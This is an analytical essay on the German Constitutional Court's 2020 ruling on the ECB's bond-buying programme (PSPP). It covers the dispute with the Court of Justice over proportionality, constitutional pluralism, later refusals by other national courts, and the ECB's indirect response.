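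The judges then went through the three steps of proportionality, looking only for manifest errors at each step, because the ECB has to make technical choices and complex forecasts. Suppose the ECB expects inflation of 0.5% without bond purchases, and a respected professor expects 1.5%. Judges cannot tell who is right, and siding with the professor would only replace one forecast with another. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), published with the full German ruling, reproduce the key passages of *Weiss*. In one of them, the Court of Justice held that monetary policy is usually controversial, so a dispute over a reasoned analysis does not by itself prove a manifest error. The ECB must still carry out its analysis carefully and accurately.

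The PSPP met this standard comfortably. Annual inflation was −0.2% in December 2014 and still only 0.6% in November 2016. The ECB had cited other central banks' practice and several studies to show that large purchases of government bonds could help. It had almost no room to cut interest rates further and had already been buying private securities for several months. The judges also noted that the purchases covered the whole euro area rather than selected countries, and that the ECB had extended the programme for fairly short periods at a time. In the last step, weighing the interests involved, they pointed to the rules that limited the central banks' losses.

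On monetary financing, the judges applied two conditions. Buying bonds in the market must not have the same effect as buying them from the government, and must not weaken the government's incentive to keep its budget sound. A bank would be acting as a go-between if it could be sure of reselling a new bond to the Eurosystem, but the judges found that several rules prevented such certainty.

| Rule | What a bank buying a new bond could not know |
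|---|---|
| A minimum wait after each issue, of undisclosed length | When the Eurosystem would buy the bond, which could be years later |
| Published monthly totals only for the wider programme | How much of one government's debt the Eurosystem would buy that month |
| A wide choice of public issuers, and of bonds with 1 to almost 31 years left to run | Which bonds the Eurosystem would choose |
| A limit of 33% of each issue and of each government's bonds | Whether the Eurosystem would still have room for this bond |

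The 33% limit is probably the most effective of these safeguards. If a government sells €9 billion of a bond, the Eurosystem can hold at most €2.97 billion of it, so other investors must hold at least €6.03 billion. However, a bank that expects the purchases to keep bond prices high can still profit without selling anything to the Eurosystem.

The Court of Justice thought governments would still try to keep their budgets sound because they could not rely on the programme continuing. A finance minister who borrowed heavily in 2018 might have to replace that debt a few years later without the Eurosystem's help. This argument was more convincing in December 2018, when net purchases were about to end, than after they resumed in November 2019.

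### The first responses in May 2020

On the day of the German ruling, the ECB (2020) published a three-paragraph statement. It took note of the judgment, said that it remained fully committed to doing everything necessary within its mandate, and recalled that the Court of Justice had found that the bank was acting within that mandate. It did not offer a new assessment of proportionality. Doing so immediately might have suggested that a national court could give the ECB orders.

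The communications office of the Court of Justice of the European Union responded on 8 May with its *Statement Following The Judgment Of The German Constitutional Court* (2020). It said that the institution never comments on a national court's judgment, but restated the rules that the German judges had declined to follow. A preliminary ruling binds the court that asked for it. Only the Court of Justice can rule that an EU institution's act is contrary to EU law, because disagreement among national courts would endanger the unity of the legal order. The office took this reasoning from *Foto-Frost*.

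The Court of Justice said that national courts must give EU law full effect because this is the only way to keep the member states equal. If German judges can release Germany from an EU act, a country whose judges claim no such power is still bound by it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported the Court on 10 May, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* (2020), and the Commission later opened proceedings against Germany.

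The statement from Luxembourg defended the Court of Justice's authority but not the reasoning in *Weiss*. Academic lawyers were already debating that reasoning, and many thought the German judgment had the weaker arguments.

### Proportionality and the limits of a power

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union provides that conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers and proportionality governs their use. Marzal (2020), in *Is the BVerfG PSPP decision "simply not comprehensible"?*, accuses the German court of confusing the two. In *Weiss*, the Court of Justice first classified the PSPP as monetary policy without using proportionality, then asked whether the ECB had used its monetary power proportionately.

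In the example of the town that closes a road outside a school, proportionality helps to decide whether the closure is reasonable, but not whether the road belongs to the town or to the region. The town exceeds its powers only if the road is the region's, whether the closure is sensible or foolish. Marzal therefore thinks that using proportionality to allocate powers would destroy the division of powers, because judges would approve any measure that did more good than harm, whoever had adopted it.

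The German court's defenders can reply that monetary and economic policy are not easy to tell apart, and that *Gauweiler* had already made proportionality a condition of a valid programme. Baroncelli (2022), in *What kind of judicial review for the European Central Bank?*, cites the German court's view that *Weiss* had "largely abandoned" the distinction by accepting the ECB's own account of its aim.

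They have found a weakness in *Weiss*, but proportionality is an odd remedy for it. If the worry is that the ECB might use price stability as a pretext, judges could check whether the evidence supports its stated aim. Brade (2020), in *PSPP mit „PEPP“*, warns that even this could lead judges to replace the bank's assessment with their own. But the risk seems small here, because with inflation at −0.2% the ECB would probably have passed such a check.

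Marzal also objects that the German court treated its own version of proportionality as universal. The Court of Justice often stops after asking whether a measure works and whether a milder one would do. In France and Britain, many lawyers regard the third step, the weighing of competing interests, as a job for legislators. The German judges had anticipated this objection by citing cases in which the Court of Justice demanded more evidence from governments and churches than it did from the ECB. As Marzal also argues, those cases show that the Court of Justice's practice varies.

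The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the German court's own case law. Guber (2020), in *Discours de la méthode*, found that all sixteen of the court's earlier decisions cited for the three-step test concerned basic rights. In older cases, the court had held that proportionality protects individual freedom and that judges generally cannot apply it to the division of powers between public bodies. Guber accepts that EU law may be stricter here than German law. But the Court of Justice usually omits the third step even in cases about basic rights, so he argues that *Weiss*, which at least discussed losses, was stricter than that court's normal practice.

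### Missing reasons

Guber thinks the German court did not prove its finding that the ECB had failed to weigh the side effects of its bond purchases. The judges had no full record of the Governing Council's deliberations, and a gap in the record does not show that the discussion never took place. He thinks the Council very probably did consider the effects on savers, house prices and weak firms.

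The ECB had also given some reasons in its decision of March 2015, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018) quotes. It called the PSPP "a proportionate measure" and explained that interest rates were at their lower limit and that purchases of private securities had not done enough. These reasons address the first two steps of the test, but the decision contained nothing comparable on the harm to savers or tenants.

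Guber thought the ECB had at most broken its duty to give reasons under Article 296 of the TFEU. The Court of Justice had discussed that duty at length in *Weiss*, yet the German judges based their finding on proportionality. They also asked more of the ECB than they normally ask of the German parliament. A German law almost never fails merely because legislators did not explain how they had weighed the interests. Under German planning law, a mistake in the weighing matters only if it is obvious and influenced the result.

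Egidy (2021), in *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making*, reads the German court's approach as procedural, since it faulted the ECB for not substantiating its assessment. That reading suggests a defence of the ruling. Members of the Bundestag debate in public and can be removed by voters, while members of the Governing Council do not and cannot, so published reasons are one of the few ways outsiders can check the ECB. This is a good argument for courts to demand fuller explanations, but it gives less support to the claim that the ECB had no power to act until it supplied them.

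### Savers, tenants and price stability

Brade argues that the priority of price stability fits poorly with the German style of proportionality, which tries to reconcile competing interests without ranking them in advance. The case for the bank's independence also depends on a clear goal with measurable results, and the goal becomes less clear as judges add further interests to weigh against it.

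Suppose a large programme would bring inflation back to target in two years and raise house prices by 10%, while a smaller one would take four years and raise them by 4%. If the ECB chose the smaller programme to protect tenants, it would miss its target for two more years for the sake of a social goal. The treaties do not specify how much extra rent would justify such a delay. Voters could punish a finance minister who made that choice badly, but they do not elect the ECB's decision-makers.

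The German court anticipated part of this objection. According to its headnotes, the ECB can take account of economic and social effects even though it has no mandate for economic or social policy. The court's defenders can add that the ECB already makes such choices when it aims for its inflation target over the "medium term", which leaves it to decide how quickly to act and how much disruption to accept. If two programmes would raise inflation equally fast, choosing the less harmful one does not give price stability a lower priority.

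This reply works for programmes that are equally effective, but proportionality's second step, the search for a milder alternative, already covers those. When the ECB has to weigh speed against side effects, the German requirement would probably expose a political element already present in its work. That could still increase the pressure on the bank. *Consistency and coherence in adjudicating the ECB’s unconventional monetary policy* mentions claims in some member states that savers had been "expropriated", and a published weighing of savers' interests against borrowers' would give both groups something to campaign against.

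Marzal objects instead that the judges' list of effects was one-sided. They emphasised delayed reforms, growing public debt and unviable firms, concerns he associates with austerity and with ordoliberalism, a German school of economics that favours firm rules for markets and public finances. They paid little attention to benefits for the wider economy and none to the environment. Marzal suspects that the judges objected more to the ECB's policy than to its lack of legal power. The judges' defenders can answer that the effects were only examples and that the court left the weighting to the ECB. But the choice of examples still mattered, because the list was the ECB's only guide to what would satisfy the judges.

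Guber argues that the judgment contradicts itself because it demands a strict separation of monetary from economic policy, yet requires the ECB to assess all the economic consequences of its monetary measures. He thinks no central bank could fully meet the second demand. A defender might reply that the ECB can consider an effect without pursuing it, just as a doctor can consider a drug's side effects without prescribing the drug to cause them. That removes most of the contradiction, but the ECB would still have to guess how many effects a court will expect it to examine.

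### The charge of arbitrariness

Under its own standard, the German court could reject *Weiss* only if the judgment was objectively arbitrary, not merely wrong. Brade finds no sign of arbitrariness. The Court of Justice recognised that proportionality binds the ECB, applied the principle cautiously, and explained that it was cautious because the forecasts were difficult.

Guber notes that the German court normally reserves phrases such as "simply not comprehensible" for rare failures by German courts, mostly lower ones. In *Weiss*, the Court of Justice discussed possible losses and classified the programme's other economic effects as indirect, so they did not count in deciding whether the ECB had kept to its mandate. Lawyers can disagree about whether that was persuasive, but the Court did not overlook those effects, because it gave a reason for setting them aside.

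When the German court's president, Andreas Voßkuhle, announced the ruling, he said that the court's powers of review would be meaningless if no challenge could ever succeed. Brade reports the remark but is not convinced by it. Defenders of the ruling can also point to the German court's repeated warnings before *Weiss*.

The critics have the stronger argument. A power must sometimes be usable, but that does not justify using it in this case. The warnings suggest that the two courts had been defending different methods for years, and in 2016 the German judges had called the result in *Gauweiler* tenable although the Court of Justice had used much the same method. A reader can follow each step of *Weiss*, so finding the last one thin is a reason to think the judgment mistaken rather than arbitrary. Brade suggests that the German court may itself have acted ultra vires, though no other court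 could annul its judgment on that ground.

### The Bundesbank's conflict of duties

The ruling placed the Bundesbank under incompatible obligations. Under EU law it had to follow the ECB's instructions and could not take instructions from national authorities, but the Federal Constitutional Court had ordered it to leave the PSPP after three months unless the Governing Council justified the programme in a new decision. The Bundesbank could not meet this condition by itself, because its president, Jens Weidmann, could only argue for such a decision in the Governing Council.

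On either court's reasoning, the Bundesbank faced no real conflict. For the Court of Justice, EU law prevails over national law, including constitutional law, and *Weiss* had settled that the programme was valid, so the Bundesbank had to keep buying bonds. The German court's view was that an ultra vires act has no legal force in Germany, so the ECB's instructions under the programme would not bind the Bundesbank once the deadline had passed.

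The German court's defenders can argue that an order to obey the law is not the kind of instruction that the independence rules forbid. They can cite the Court of Justice's own 2003 ruling that independence does not exempt the ECB from the law. But that case concerned EU legislation that applied to the ECB as a whole. A German order would have withdrawn the largest national central bank from a joint programme on the basis of a constitution that does not bind the other central banks.

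The ECB could have eased the conflict by releasing the Bundesbank from its purchases. Under the programme, each national central bank bought its own country's bonds, but the Court of Justice noted in *Weiss* that the rules let the Governing Council make exceptions case by case, so others might have bought German bonds instead. But this would have allowed a national court to exempt one member from a common policy, and other countries could have asked for the same treatment.

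If the Bundesbank had stopped buying bonds without permission, the ECB could have sued it in Luxembourg, and if it had continued, the complainants could have returned to the German court. No higher court could have resolved the contradiction. Brade describes this as a conflict of obedience within the system of central banks. He nevertheless expected the ruling to have little practical effect on the PSPP, because the German court had allowed the ECB to supply the missing reasons afterwards. The Governing Council had until early August 2020 to do so.

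## The case for leaving the final say unsettled

Constitutional pluralists would rather leave open which court has the last word on the limits of the EU's powers, while supporters of the German court and of the Court of Justice agree that one court should have it. These legal theorists hold that EU law and national constitutional law are separate orders with no ranking between them, and that judges on both sides take more care while the final say is unsettled.

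### Two legal orders without a ranking

The theory began with Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher who later sat in the European Parliament for the Scottish National Party. In a 1992 lecture, which Besson (2004) quotes, he described a view that sovereign states are "the passing phenomena of a few centuries" and that nobody need regret their passing.

*The Cosmopolitan Local* (Walker, 2010) explains that MacCormick started from two incompatible accounts of EU law. On one account, the member states have lent the EU their powers and can take them back, so national constitutions have the final say. On the other, the EU's institutions are an independent authority within the field the treaties gave them. MacCormick thought each account was correct from within its own legal order. He held that a legal order exists wherever working institutions make and apply a coherent body of rules, and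 that it can continue to exist without being subordinate or superior to another.

The Bundesbank is bound by both EU law and the German constitution, much as a person with two passports may owe military service to two countries. Each body of law gives a clear answer about which court has the final say, and neither answer is wrong because the other exists. The disagreement causes trouble only if the two courts give the Bundesbank incompatible orders at the same time.

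In *From Constitutional Pluralism to a Pluralistic Constitution?*, Menéndez (2011) reads MacCormick as arguing that similar legal systems and political bargaining keep such conflicts rare, even without a single sovereign. MacCormick seems not to have been wholly satisfied with this answer. In the later 1990s he moved to a milder position, in which both the EU and national legal orders sit under international law. Menéndez considers this position unfinished because international politics plainly fails to settle comparable conflicts elsewhere in the world.

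Poiares Maduro, a former Advocate General at the Court of Justice, makes a more ambitious version of this argument in his essay *Three Claims of Constitutional Pluralism*. He argues that the final say is unsettled in fact and should be, because the EU and national legal orders correct each other's failings. National parliaments tend to ignore foreigners whom their decisions affect, and EU law makes them take those people into account. Acting together, states can also control things that none could control alone. National constitutions guard against the EU gaining too much power.

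The philosopher Alexander Somek denies that the question is open. EU law does not void a national judgment that defies it, so in his view a state may let its judges defy the EU as long as it is willing to pay damages. Poiares Maduro answers that states also pay damages for breaking their own constitutions, and nobody concludes that those constitutions are optional. He adds that the EU can fine its members, whereas the US federal government cannot fine the states. In October 2021, for example, the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order about its judges. But Maduro's reply supports the Court of Justice's claim to the final say at least as much as it supports pluralism.

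The pluralists have a better argument from the states' silence. Governments have revised the treaties several times without overturning the Court of Justice's primacy rule, but this is weak evidence that they consented to it. Kumm and Ferreres Comella (2004) point out in *The Future of Constitutional Conflict in the European Union* that overturning the rule would have required unanimity, so the failure to do so is little evidence of what most states wanted. If the states accepted anything, it was probably the unsettled situation, in which the Court of Justice claims primacy and several national courts attach conditions.

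A threat to refuse can restrain a court even if nobody ever carries it out. Suppose the Court of Justice gains 2 from a broad reading of the EU's powers that national courts accept, and loses 10 from one that a national court rejects. If p is the chance of rejection, its expected gain is:

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

This turns negative once p exceeds one in six, so even a fairly small chance of refusal is enough to make the Court of Justice hold back. A national court faces a similar calculation, because it may lose influence over later EU case law if it openly breaks with the Court of Justice. Joseph Weiler, a scholar of EU law, compared the situation to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

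The comparison also shows pluralism's weak point. It offers judges ways to avoid a clash, but no rule for which court the Bundesbank should obey if the judges fail. Somek complains that pluralists have no answer when people most need one. Poiares Maduro accepts that they leave the question open, but replies that their methods make it arise less often.

### The *Solange* cases

The pluralists' favourite example began in 1967, when a Frankfurt trading firm, Internationale Handelsgesellschaft, obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal. European rules required a deposit, and the firm lost part of it when it failed to export the full amount in time. A Frankfurt court thought this violated the firm's rights under the Basic Law and asked the Court of Justice whether the rules were valid.

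The Court of Justice replied in 1970 that national constitutional rights could not affect the validity of Community law. But it also held that Community law itself protected fundamental rights, drawing on the constitutional traditions that the member states shared. The Court examined the deposit by that standard and approved it.

The Frankfurt judges were not satisfied and turned to the German constitutional court. On 29 May 1974 it held, by five votes to three, that it would review Community law against the Basic Law's rights "so long as" (*solange*) the Community lacked an elected parliament with law-making powers and a written catalogue of rights comparable to Germany's. The court had claimed a power to refuse Community law, but it did not use it. It found that the deposit violated no German right either, and the firm lost again.

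Over the next twelve years, the Community's protection of rights improved. In 1977 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly declared that they would respect fundamental rights. In 1979 the Court of Justice heard the case of Liselotte Hauer, a German landowner whom the authorities had forbidden to plant vines. The judges ruled against her only after comparing what the German, Italian and Irish constitutions allowed a state to do with private land.

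On 22 October 1986, in a case about an import licence for preserved mushrooms, the German court reversed its earlier formula. It would no longer review Community legislation against the Basic Law's rights so long as the Community generally protected rights to a standard substantially similar to Germany's. This was less than the court had demanded before, which was a binding catalogue of rights, something the Community did not have until 2009. The court also kept the power to resume its review if standards fell.

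The German threat does not fully explain the European rights. The Court of Justice had first mentioned fundamental rights in 1969, and it decided another important rights case two weeks before the German ruling of May 1974. German and Italian judges had been voicing doubts for some years by then, so pressure from national courts probably contributed, but no one can say how much of the change the ruling itself caused.

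The exchange worked partly because the German court had asked for better protection of rights, which the Community could provide in every country without giving any other state reason to object. The court's 2020 demand was harder to meet in a way that benefited everyone, because a central bank that gives more weight to savers' interests gives less to someone else's.

An Italian case shows that the method still worked shortly before the PSPP ruling. In 2015 the Court of Justice told Italian judges to disregard time limits that were letting people accused of serious VAT fraud escape trial. Italy's constitutional court thought this would punish people under rules they could not have foreseen. In 2017 it sent the Court of Justice a second set of questions and made clear that it would refuse to comply if the answer stayed the same. The Court of Justice gave way that December.

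The German court could also have made a second reference after *Weiss*, telling the Court of Justice that its review of proportionality was too thin. That would have delayed a case already five years old, and the German judges could say that they had already warned the Court of Justice in their 2017 questions. But a pluralist can reasonably fault them for not asking again.

### Courts under political control

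The arrangement relies on judges wanting to avoid a clash. In *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism*, published before the German ruling, Kelemen and Pech argue that this condition no longer holds and that the theory is now dangerous. They argue that if respected judges in Karlsruhe may set EU law aside in the name of their constitution, judges installed by a ruling party in Budapest or Warsaw may do the same.

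Their examples came from Hungary and Poland. In 2016 Hungary's constitutional court, by then controlled by the governing party, claimed the power to review EU acts for violations of the country's sovereignty and constitutional identity, citing case law from the German court, among others. The case arose from the government's opposition to taking in refugees under an EU quota. In 2018 Poland's government published a defence of its changes to the judiciary, which the Commission said allowed politicians to interfere systematically with the courts. In that defence, the government stated that the EU's legal system rests on "constitutional pluralism".

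Kelemen and Pech compare pluralism to nullification, the claim of some American states that they could disregard federal laws they considered unconstitutional. Segregationists revived that claim in the 1950s to keep black children out of white schools. Kelemen and Pech call on pluralists to withdraw their theory and return to the primacy of EU law as the Court of Justice defines it. Halmai (2022) notes that Kelemen had conceded in earlier work that pluralism may once have been a useful stage in the EU's development.

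The deterrence calculation above strengthens their objection. The threat of refusal restrains the Court of Justice only if a narrower reading makes refusal less likely. If a captured court will refuse whenever its government wants it to, the Court of Justice gains nothing from a narrower reading and may as well choose the one it prefers. Pluralists tolerate the disruption because the threat is supposed to restrain the Court of Justice, but a captured court causes that disruption without providing the restraint.

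It is less clear that abandoning constitutional pluralism would help. The Court of Justice has insisted on the primacy of EU law since 1964, and a government prepared to ignore its judgments can ignore that one too. As Kelemen and Pech themselves point out, Poland's government pushed its changes through by ordinary laws that violated the Polish constitution, so no theory about respecting national constitutions could have justified them. The theory did make such governments look more respectable. *Is Constitutional Pluralism Illiberal?* responds to this criticism by returning to MacCormick's writings, and concludes that his pluralism is neither purely liberal nor inherently illiberal.

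### Refusals before and after 2020

Böttner (2021), in *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, calls the ruling a dangerous precedent because of the German court's authority among Europe's highest courts. Several other constitutional courts have indeed adopted the German view that the Court of Justice can itself exceed its powers, according to the Hungarian legal scholar Csapodi. But they took it mostly from the Maastricht judgment of 1993, and two courts had acted on similar ideas well before 2020.

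The Czech Constitutional Court was the first to declare a judgment of the Court of Justice ultra vires, on 31 January 2012. When Czechoslovakia split, people who had worked for employers based in the Slovak half received Slovak pensions, which were lower. The Constitutional Court required a supplement for Czech citizens. In 2011 the Court of Justice, answering a different Czech court, allowed the supplement but held that paying it only to Czech citizens living in the country was discrimination. The Constitutional Court replied that the break-up of a state was not an ordinary case of people moving between countries, so the EU's rules on migrant workers' pensions did not apply. The dispute was largely between two Czech courts, and few people outside the country noticed it.

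On 6 December 2016, Denmark's Supreme Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice. The firm Ajos had dismissed a 60-year-old man and denied him severance pay because he could draw a pension, as Danish law then provided. The Court of Justice held that this was age discrimination and that Danish judges had to disregard the law. It relied on the unwritten principle from *Mangold*, which the German court had accepted in *Honeywell*. Eight of the nine Danish judges held that Denmark's law on joining the EU gave them no authority to apply such a principle against a clear statute in a dispute between private parties. Parliament had already changed the severance rule, so the refusal affected only older cases.

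The German ruling received far more attention than either of these. Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, called it one of the most important judgments in the EU's history, and Hungary's justice minister, Judit Varga, welcomed it too. In March 2021 Morawiecki asked the Polish Constitutional Tribunal whether the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice read them, were compatible with Poland's constitution.

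The Tribunal answered on 7 October 2021, in decision K 3/21, with two judges dissenting. It held that parts of Articles 1 and 19 of the Treaty on European Union were unconstitutional to the extent that they let EU bodies act outside the powers Poland had conferred, or let Polish judges question the appointment of other judges. This went much further than the German ruling, which had rejected part of one judgment about one programme. The Tribunal did not refer any questions to the Court of Justice first. When Morawiecki defended the decision in the European Parliament twelve days later, he quoted constitutional courts in several other countries, including Germany's.

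Polish officials certainly used the German ruling, but the dates suggest that it did not cause the Polish one. The governing party had put its own choices on the Tribunal in December 2015. On 8 April 2020 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend its new disciplinary chamber for judges, and that same month the chamber asked the Tribunal whether such orders were binding. On 20 April the Tribunal declared unconstitutional a resolution by which Poland's Supreme Court had tried to apply an earlier Court of Justice judgment. The German ruling came two weeks later. The Tribunal answered the chamber's question in July 2021, holding that Poland did not have to obey such orders.

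Romania's conflict also had domestic causes. In 2018 its parliament had created a special section of prosecutors to investigate judges, which critics saw as a way to intimidate them. On 18 May 2021 the Court of Justice set strict conditions for such a body and held that Romanian judges had to disregard national rules that did not meet them. Three weeks later the Romanian Constitutional Court held that ordinary judges could not review a law's compatibility with EU law once it had found the law constitutional. The Court of Justice rejected that position in December 2021, and the Romanian parliament abolished the section in March 2022.

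France offers the most direct test of whether other national courts would follow the German one, because its government asked for a similar ruling. In 2020 the Court of Justice restricted the storage of everybody's phone and internet records. The French government urged the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard the judgment on the ground that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. On 21 April 2021 the Conseil d'État refused, holding that it was not its task to check whether EU institutions had kept to their powers. It did reserve the right to set EU law aside where a French constitutional requirement had no equivalent protection in EU law, and it interpreted the judgment flexibly enough to leave most of the storage in place. Hungary's constitutional court was also cautious. In December 2021 the government sought its help against a Court of Justice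 judgment on asylum, but the court declined to review the judgment.

If the German example had strongly encouraged other courts to defy the EU's Court of Justice, independent courts with a grievance against it should have been the first to follow, but the French court chose not to. The example may still have made defiance less politically damaging. A Polish minister could defend it more easily on television by pointing to Germany. Nobody has measured that effect, and measuring it would be hard because the Polish government had already shown that it would accept serious consequences.

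### How to recognise bad faith

Pluralists reply to Kelemen and Pech that one can condemn the Polish decision without condemning every refusal. *Constructive Versus Destructive Conflict* draws the distinction in its title and treats interference with the appointment and discipline of Polish judges as a threat to the whole system of courts. The reply succeeds only if someone can apply the distinction to a real judgment.

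In 2004, while the member states were considering a constitution for Europe that French and Dutch voters later rejected, Kumm and Ferreres Comella proposed criteria for when national courts should set EU law aside. They argued that courts should do so only to make up for a lasting structural weakness in the EU, and they advised hesitation in disputes over competence. They foresaw that governments outvoted in Brussels would continue the dispute in their own constitutional courts. They also noted that an act which is ultra vires, or beyond the EU's powers, for one state must be so for all.

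They were more permissive where a national constitution contains a specific, unambiguous rule. They argued that because EU laws are made less democratically than national constitutions, judges should respect a country's clear choice on a matter of fundamental importance. Requiring such a rule would exclude vague appeals to sovereignty and limit the damage to common rules.

This criterion produces awkward results. It counts against the German ruling, which rested on abstract principles of democracy and conferral and needed a long argument about proportionality. But in 2018 Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority to add a constitutional ban on settling any foreign population in the country. The criterion favours that rule because it is so specific, yet Kelemen had warned that governments could escape their obligations this way.

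Poiares Maduro instead wants each court to keep its own point of view but follow shared principles that protect the coherence of European law, much as distinct melodies fit together in counterpoint. In earlier work he asked judges to base their decisions on reasons that every other court could apply. But a dishonest court can formally meet this requirement. Any court could apply the principle that the EU has only the powers the states conferred on it, and both the German court and the Polish Tribunal relied on it.

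Three simpler signs that a national court acted in good faith are that it gave the Court of Justice a chance to answer first, left a workable way to end the conflict, and was independent of its government.

| Refusal | Had the Court of Justice answered? | What could end the conflict? | Was the refusing court independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 2012 | Yes, to another Czech court | The court named nothing | Yes |
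| Denmark, 2016 | Yes, to the same court | A change to Denmark's accession law | Yes |
| Germany, 2020 | Yes, to the same court | A new, reasoned ECB decision | Yes |
| Poland, K 3/21, 2021 | Yes on judges' appointments, to other Polish courts | A change to the treaties or the constitution | No |
| Romania, 2021 | Yes, to lower courts | A change to the constitution | Disputed |

The first sign barely distinguishes the cases. On the second, the German and Danish courts do well, but the Czech court does worse than Romania's, even though nobody accuses the Czech court of serving its government. Only independence clearly distinguishes the Polish decision from the others, and a court cannot certify its own independence.

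An outside body has to do that, and in Poland's case two did. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU institution, found that a panel of the Tribunal was not a lawful court because one of its members had been improperly appointed. On 18 December 2025, in *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23), the Court of Justice held that the Tribunal's decisions of July and October 2021 had breached the primacy of EU law and the right to effective judicial protection. It also held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of serious flaws in the appointment of three of its judges and its president. Poland's government had changed two years earlier, and the country no longer contested the case.

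This only partly helps the pluralists. The finding about independence gives them the distinction they need, but the Court of Justice made it. If that court decides which national courts may take part in the conversation, it already holds much of the final say. Its judges also held that no national court, captured or not, may determine the limits of the EU's powers by itself, and this applies to the German Constitutional Court as much as to its Polish counterpart. Pluralists would do better to rely on the human rights court, which has no stake in the extent of the EU's powers. It can protect the fairness of trials, but it has no general authority to inspect constitutional courts.

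### A chamber of EU and national judges

In June 2020 Joseph Weiler and Daniel Sarmiento, a Spanish scholar of EU law, proposed settling such disputes inside the Court of Justice. A new appeal chamber would decide only whether the EU had exceeded its powers. Six of the Court's judges would sit with six from national constitutional or supreme courts, under the Court's president. In the PSPP case, the German court could have appealed against *Weiss* to this chamber instead of rejecting it.

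Weiler had suggested a separate court of this kind in the 1990s. The idea came up again when a convention drafted the failed European constitution, and Kumm and Ferreres Comella record that it was rejected. The idea is attractive because the EU would no longer be the sole judge of its own powers. Half the seats would go to people whose careers do not depend on the EU. The chamber's answer would also be the same in all 27 countries, which a national refusal cannot achieve.

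Sitting constitutional judges bring a different loyalty, even though, as critics can point out, the Court of Justice already has a judge from every member state and already rules on competence. Governments decide whether the Court's judges get another term, and those judges spend their working lives on EU law.

Defining the chamber's jurisdiction would be harder. Before it could accept the appeal in the PSPP case, the chamber would have had to decide whether the ECB had exceeded its powers or only explained itself badly, and most of the dispute was about that question.

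Captured courts would also send judges. If 2 of the 27 highest courts were under political control, and the six national seats went to courts drawn by lot, the chance that at least one such court had a seat would be:

1 − (21 × 20) / (27 × 26) ≈ 0.40

That chance is high, but the problem would be small because the judge would have only about a twelfth of the votes. A captured court acting alone, as Poland's did, can block EU law throughout its country. The proposal therefore deals with Kelemen and Pech's objection rather better than pure pluralism does, provided the captured court accepts the chamber's decision. If the national and Luxembourg judges voted as blocs, though, the president or a tie-breaking rule would decide the case, and the dispute over the final say would shift to who presides.

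The German court might not accept the chamber's authority either. It says the Basic Law does not allow an EU body to define the EU's powers, and a chamber of the Court of Justice would still be an EU body. But German judges would probably find it much harder to call a decision arbitrary if colleagues from Italy, Spain and the Czech Republic had signed it.

Creating the chamber would almost certainly require a treaty amendment, because Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union provides for a Court of Justice with one judge from each state. Every member state would have to ratify the amendment, including any whose government finds the present uncertainty useful.

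## Whether the ruling constrained the ECB

The German court gave the ECB three months to justify the PSPP in a new decision or lose the Bundesbank's participation. The ECB kept buying bonds with the Bundesbank taking part, and in April 2021 the German court refused to intervene again. The ruling did very little to limit the volume of bonds purchased. It may still have changed how the ECB explains itself and how willing the German court is to issue such a ruling again.

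### The ECB's indirect answer

Ignoring the ruling would have left the Bundesbank with conflicting duties, but answering it directly would have made the ECB seem to take orders from a national court. The Governing Council instead discussed the PSPP at its regular monetary policy meeting on 3 and 4 June 2020 and published an account of the discussion on 25 June.

In the ECB's account, its chief economist, Philip Lane, defended the bond purchases by roughly following the steps of a proportionality test. He argued that the purchases worked because government bond yields strongly influence what firms and households pay to borrow, and that other instruments would have needed "extraordinary adjustment" to move inflation as much. He said the programmes also contained safeguards against side effects such as fiscal dominance, in which a central bank keeps interest rates low because governments could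 not otherwise afford their debts. Lane added that preserving jobs did most for families' financial security, which partly answers the German judges' concern for savers.

The council's members broadly agreed that the benefits had so far "clearly outweighed" the harm, even if some would weight the two differently, according to Business Recorder's *Hitting back at German court challenge, ECB defends bond buys*. They also conceded, in a passage that BusinessDay quoted, that unintended effects could grow over time and exceed the benefits.

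The German court had asked for a new decision that demonstrated proportionality. Two of the council's six decisions on 4 June concerned the wider programme that included the PSPP. The Eurosystem would keep buying €20 billion of securities a month, plus a temporary €120 billion by the end of the year, and would replace bonds that matured. The text of the two decisions, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) reproduces, does not mention proportionality, and the council's assessment of it appears only in the account of the discussion.

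MNI's *ECB accounts show debate on PEPP expansion timing* called the ECB's meeting account "an apparent rejoinder" to the German court, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ described it as an indirect response. But the ECB routinely publishes such accounts, so it could satisfy the German court without openly acknowledging that it had complied.

The ECB also released confidential papers indirectly. The Bundesbank asked for the council's reasoning on proportionality, and on 24 June the council allowed it to pass documents to the German government, which could show them to parliament. This meant the ECB was dealing with one of its own members rather than with a national authority. The political scientist Andreas Wimmel notes in *In der Geheimschutzstelle* (2020) that the papers included reports and analyses of the PSPP from 2014 and 2015. If those papers weighed the side effects, the ECB had already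 done much of what the German judges found missing, and the ruling led it to disclose earlier analysis more than to produce new analysis.

### The review in Berlin

The documents reached the Finance Ministry on 26 June. The ministry forwarded all eight to the Bundestag the same day. In an accompanying letter, it concluded that the ECB had balanced the interests comprehensibly and that the Bundesbank could carry on. The ECB had blacked out some passages, which the ministry thought should be acceptable "also to the Federal Constitutional Court". The government later said that it had spent several weeks examining the matter before the letter was sent.

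Members of the Bundestag could read the papers in parliament's Secret Records Office from that weekend. On 2 July the Bundestag passed a resolution declaring that the ECB had met the German court's requirements. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had drafted it with two opposition parties, the liberal FDP and the Greens. The right-wing AfD voted against it and the Left abstained. Three FDP members and one Christian Democrat broke with their parties and explained their objections in writing.

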